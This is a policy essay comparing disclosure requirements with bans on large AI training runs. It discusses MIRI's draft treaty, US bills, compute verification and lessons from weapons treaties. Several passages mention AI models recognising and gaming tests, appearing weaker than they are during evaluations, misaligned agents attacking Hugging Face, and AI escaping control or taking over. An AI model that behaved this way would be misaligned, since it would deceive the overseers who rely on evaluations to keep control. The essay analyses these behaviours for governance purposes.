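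A requirement to disclose a safety framework is more vulnerable to such a challenge than a requirement to report FLOP. A developer that has to describe how its model might contribute to a catastrophe is giving an opinion, and it may believe the danger is exaggerated. SB 53 reduces the problem by letting developers choose their own methods and thresholds. It also covers risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, that are further from political speech than misinformation is. A confidential notice giving the number of chips and the length of a training run would be easier to defend because, like a tax return, it reports facts about the company's own operations.

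## Does AI development call for bans as well as disclosure?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States let a developer train a model of any size as long as it files the right documents. Some researchers and politicians want governments to ban the largest training runs, at least until somebody can show that the resulting models are safe.

### Why a report may not be enough

Disclosure deters people through the reactions that follow it, such as customers leaving or a prosecutor opening a case. That can work for bribery, because a government can still dismiss a corrupt official and cancel the contract he awarded for a bribe. Supporters of an AI ban worry about a model that escapes human control or helps someone start a pandemic, and no later reaction could undo either.

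A developer may also report a dangerous run truthfully and go ahead with it. In the earlier example, reporting a run cost $30 million, which is little to a company that expects to earn $5 billion from the model. Suppose the run also has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, twenty times the gain. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 million and the run is still profitable. Under a ban, the state can punish the company for the run even if it causes no damage. If the penalty would cost the company its whole value, a 10% chance of getting caught cancels the $5 billion gain.

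The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, has drafted a treaty to stop the largest AI training runs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that governments have to act before a dangerous model exists. Once one does, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which is harder because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. They also want a stricter standard than nuclear treaties have met, because they think a single superintelligence, meaning an AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs anyway.

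Their case depends on how likely such a disaster is. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, but acknowledge that experts disagree. Someone who expects serious but repairable harms has much less reason to prefer a ban, because the usual fines, lawsuits and new rules can address those harms.

### Proposals to forbid large runs

Miotti (2023) made an early proposal for a ban in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Countries would prohibit AI systems above an agreed amount of compute and negotiate over an agency to enforce the limit.

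Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a national ban in September 2026. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently forbid superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules for reviewing models. Violators could get 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

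Their definition of superintelligence covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Prosecutors would have to prove how capable a model was, and the accused could dispute how broad the range had to be. The pause would be easier to enforce because it depends on a size limit. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* gives that limit as 10²⁵ operations.

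The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, according to Landes. But the bill was still in committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

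Prison sentences deter only people who think the authorities might catch them. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" that would make a forbidden training run physically difficult. They compare it with income tax, which employers withhold before paying the worker and auditors check later. For AI, withholding would mean building chips that enforce a limit on computation or that need a licence to keep working. Governments would also limit chip production, register the chips and check who buys them. Inspectors would then audit the supply chain and the computing records, and regulators could seize chips or fine data centres.

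A reliable limit built into the chip would work even if inspectors rarely caught anyone, but Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the hardware is not ready. Until it is, their plan relies on registers, export controls and inspections. A disclosure-first regime also needs registers and inspections.

MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. Some freely available models used more than that, such as China's DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴, though people could keep using existing models. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report it in advance and show officials its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² would need no permission.

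Owners would also have to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, in a monitored data centre. At top speed, 16 of these chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone who wanted to reach these totals faster would need a bigger cluster, which is easier to find.

The draft also removes the need to prove purpose. It treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for. This resembles a proxy crime, since it could catch somebody with a harmless project. Officials could approve exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, so an honest developer could ask for approval first.

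If a country broke the rules, the others would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage, seize or bomb its AI hardware, and the treaty would forbid retaliation. A country could leave on a year's notice but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such an agreement. The threat of force is also least believable against the United States and China, which have nuclear weapons and would each hold a veto on the council that runs the treaty.

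### Banning research as well as computing

Better algorithms would weaken even a strict limit on compute. At the slowest rate of improvement mentioned earlier, which Scher and colleagues also use, in a little over four years a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²², and its developer would no longer need permission. The draft treaty therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade the inspectors.

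Research is much harder to detect than a large training run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

The study lists 28 ways to enforce a research ban or check that people are obeying it. For secret projects, Scher puts most trust in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The SEC gives its informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add asylum for informants and their families. In declared laboratories, software could scan code for forbidden work without showing the code to inspectors. Officials could also review every run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A researcher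 who found a better method in secret would then need a large secret data centre to make full use of it.

Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort going into such research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law. That guess is plausible for companies that depend on investors. A government with a secret data centre is a harder problem, and it becomes harder as AI systems take over research, because a secret project would then need chips but no human experts who might talk. Scher also warns that officials could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

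### The case for disclosure first

Supporters of starting with disclosure argue that officials don't yet know what to forbid. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put this idea into a bill they introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a federal testing programme, which would give legislators evidence for later rules. The bill is stricter than a reporting duty, and a company that released such a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The registry that McKernon and colleagues designed is milder, since developers would only have to supply information.

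MIRI's researchers agree that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, but for that reason they would set the limit low.

Officials may also learn less from the reports than Congress hopes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that a law could define a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. The blogger accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California while keeping another "for real". Scher adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a good test result is weak evidence of safety.

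A ban could also send the work abroad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a commercial interest in the question but makes a serious argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. MIRI's own estimates partly support this concern. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might need only a couple of years to catch up.

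This objection is strong against a national ban but weaker against a treaty. Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear talks with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Los Angeles Times reported. But Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead and supports limits on chip exports to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China may therefore reject his terms.

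Opponents also fear that a ban would drive developers into secrecy, much as Richardson expected of companies that paid bribes. This objection is weaker against MIRI's draft because developers would report only the runs that the treaty allows. Inspectors would look for forbidden runs by checking for chips and electricity use that the reports don't explain. However, officials would learn nothing from developers who went into hiding, some of whom might have described their work under a disclosure-first regime.

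### What two weapons treaties show

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or keeping germ weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then built the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them in institutes that looked civilian.

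In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not investigate on site. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was mainly from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Disclosure without inspections did no better than the ban. Members of the convention began exchanging yearly declarations about their laboratories in 1987, and the Soviet ones left out the weapons programme. The Soviet case is therefore evidence against both bans and disclosure rules when compliance isn't verified. It also supports Scher's trust in insiders, although the first important defector came forward about fifteen years after the programme's major expansion began. Most other members appear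 to have obeyed the ban, but nobody can be sure without inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, banned chemical weapons and required countries to declare any they had and destroy them under inspection. The treaty did not punish countries for what they declared, which gave them a safe harbour for past conduct. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of this declared stock in July 2023.

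The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for industry resemble thresholds for AI. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A country must declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors can visit sites that make more than 200. Countries may make nerve agents such as sarin only in very small amounts, for purposes such as medical research and protection against attack.

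Some countries hid weapons even after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, Libya's new government declared mustard-gas shells that he had concealed. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the treaty's investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and less than six months later somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a type of nerve agent that Russia had never declared.

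Inspectors could confirm that countries had destroyed what they declared much more easily than they could find what countries had not declared. Any member can demand a search of any site in another member country at short notice, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. One likely reason is that a search that found nothing would embarrass the government that demanded it and invite a search in return.

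A large AI training run should be easier to find than a secret germ laboratory, because the run needs thousands of chips from a few manufacturers, while the laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory. Small experiments with algorithms are more like the laboratory in how easily they can be hidden. Limits on chemicals can stay the same for decades because the lethal dose of sarin doesn't change, whereas the compute needed to train an AI model of a given capability falls every year.

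Other differences make an AI ban harder to enforce. Inspectors can burn mustard gas, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy before they arrive. Many armies had lost interest in chemical weapons by the 1990s. Governments and companies expect AI to bring wealth and military power, so they have more to gain by cheating. The chemical weapons treaty survived Syria's violations, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, an AI treaty could not survive one comparable failure.

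### Report, inspect, forbid

Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could build up to their proposed treaty in stages, as governments have often done in arms control. In their plan, progress depends on growing political will, but they give no test for when to take the next step. The table adds triggers that a government could check.

| Step | What governments would do | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
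| Report | Track chips, exchange confidential information and give notice of large runs | None needed, because this forbids nothing |
| Inspect | Test ways to check how data centres use their chips | Reports that officials cannot confirm, or a serious accident |
| Forbid | Ban runs above a limit and restrict research | Evidence of danger, and inspectors who could detect a forbidden run |
| Relax | Raise or remove the limit | Years of success in making AI systems safe, and controls on misuse |

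The lower the compute limit, the harder it would be for inspectors to rule out a forbidden run. In the earlier example, an operator had 100,000 chips and 876 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours, so inspectors could rule one out once the operator had accounted for more than 92% of its total. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 700,000 chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for more than 99.9%.

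A government could therefore enforce a high limit first and lower it as its methods improved. But the limits that are easiest to verify would miss many of the models that worry supporters of a ban, including most of the Claude models released in 2026.

Deciding what counts as evidence of danger is harder. MIRI wants development to stop before AI systems can automate AI research, so tests of that ability are one possible trigger. But developers might avoid the tests or make a model look weak. A serious accident would be harder to dispute, but governments that waited for one might wait too long. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet.

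Independent evaluators working inside AI companies could make test results more trustworthy. Amodei's plan would first give such evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to extend the arrangement to countries such as China. He says the steps need not happen in that order, and he does not propose halting training. His November essay goes further than disclosure by adding legal speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

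Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators, but thezvi thinks neither has given them full access, partly to protect trade secrets. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Sanders and Casar would reverse the order by pausing development first and letting it resume once a regulator had rules. The government could then act without anyone having to prove danger first. But a Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by not funding the regulator, and officials would have no new models to learn from.

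MIRI objects to starting with reports because delay lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret data centres. A reporting law could reduce that risk by including from the start the restrictions that would otherwise come later. Under MIRI's draft, for example, officials could refuse a run if the developer did not let them see enough of its data. A national law could likewise suspend a company's large runs whenever the company failed to explain missing chip-hours, without a new vote in the legislature.
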